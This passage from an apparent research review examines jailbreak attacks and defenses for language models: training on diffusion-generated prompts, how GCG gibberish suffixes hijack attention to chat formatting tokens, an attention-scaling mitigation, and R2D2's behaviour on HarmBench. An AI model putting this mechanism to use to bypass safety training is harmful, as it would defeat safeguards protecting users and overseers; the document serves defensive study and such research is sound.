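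The prompts that the original model refused were still of some use in training. The model trained on them resisted on 39% of behaviours, an attack success rate of 61%, compared with 88% for CAT in the main test, though the two figures may come from different settings. Exposure to the generator's style, or to a wider range of wordings, may have helped.

Varying the number of prompts supports the idea of coverage more directly. As the number of distinct diffusion prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed near 40%. More varied data therefore improved protection without increasing over-refusal. The test prompts came from the same generator, so the result shows better coverage of that generator's output, which may or may not extend to prompts that people write.

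### How gibberish suffixes capture attention

Safety fine-tuning on GCG suffixes may generalize less because of how the suffixes work inside a model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimized on a single request. They traced attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens come between the user's prompt and the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all the previously successful attacks failed.

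To measure a text's influence, they compared its contribution with the total attention output at the last token before the answer:

$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

A text's score is the dot product of its contribution and the total output, divided by the squared length of the total. If the total is (4, 0), and the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request lost most of its influence. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55.

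Weakening this effect stopped many attacks without any training. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the prompt to the formatting tokens to a tenth of their size. On a set of GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma2-2B and to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most about two points.

Under this account, a model trained on suffixes might learn only to distrust unusual text that dominates the tokens just before the answer. It would then resist suffixes of different lengths and from different optimizers, on any harmful subject, but be no better at resisting a paraphrase, which has no separate suffix. This would fit Howe and colleagues' finding that training on suffixes didn't reliably protect classifiers when the gibberish came at the beginning.

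Alternatively, the model might learn to give weight to the harmful request whatever text surrounds it. That would also help against fluent attacks that leave the request in plain words, which could explain why training on gibberish stopped DeepInception but not PAIR. If so, whether the request keeps its wording matters more than whether the added text is natural.

Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly studied one small model and GCG, and they didn't measure whether training on suffixes changes these attention patterns. R2D2's behaviour hints that it learned the narrower lesson. It complied with HarmBench's contextual requests less than half as often with a GCG suffix optimized against it than without one, whereas a model that had only learned to ignore the suffix should have complied about equally often.
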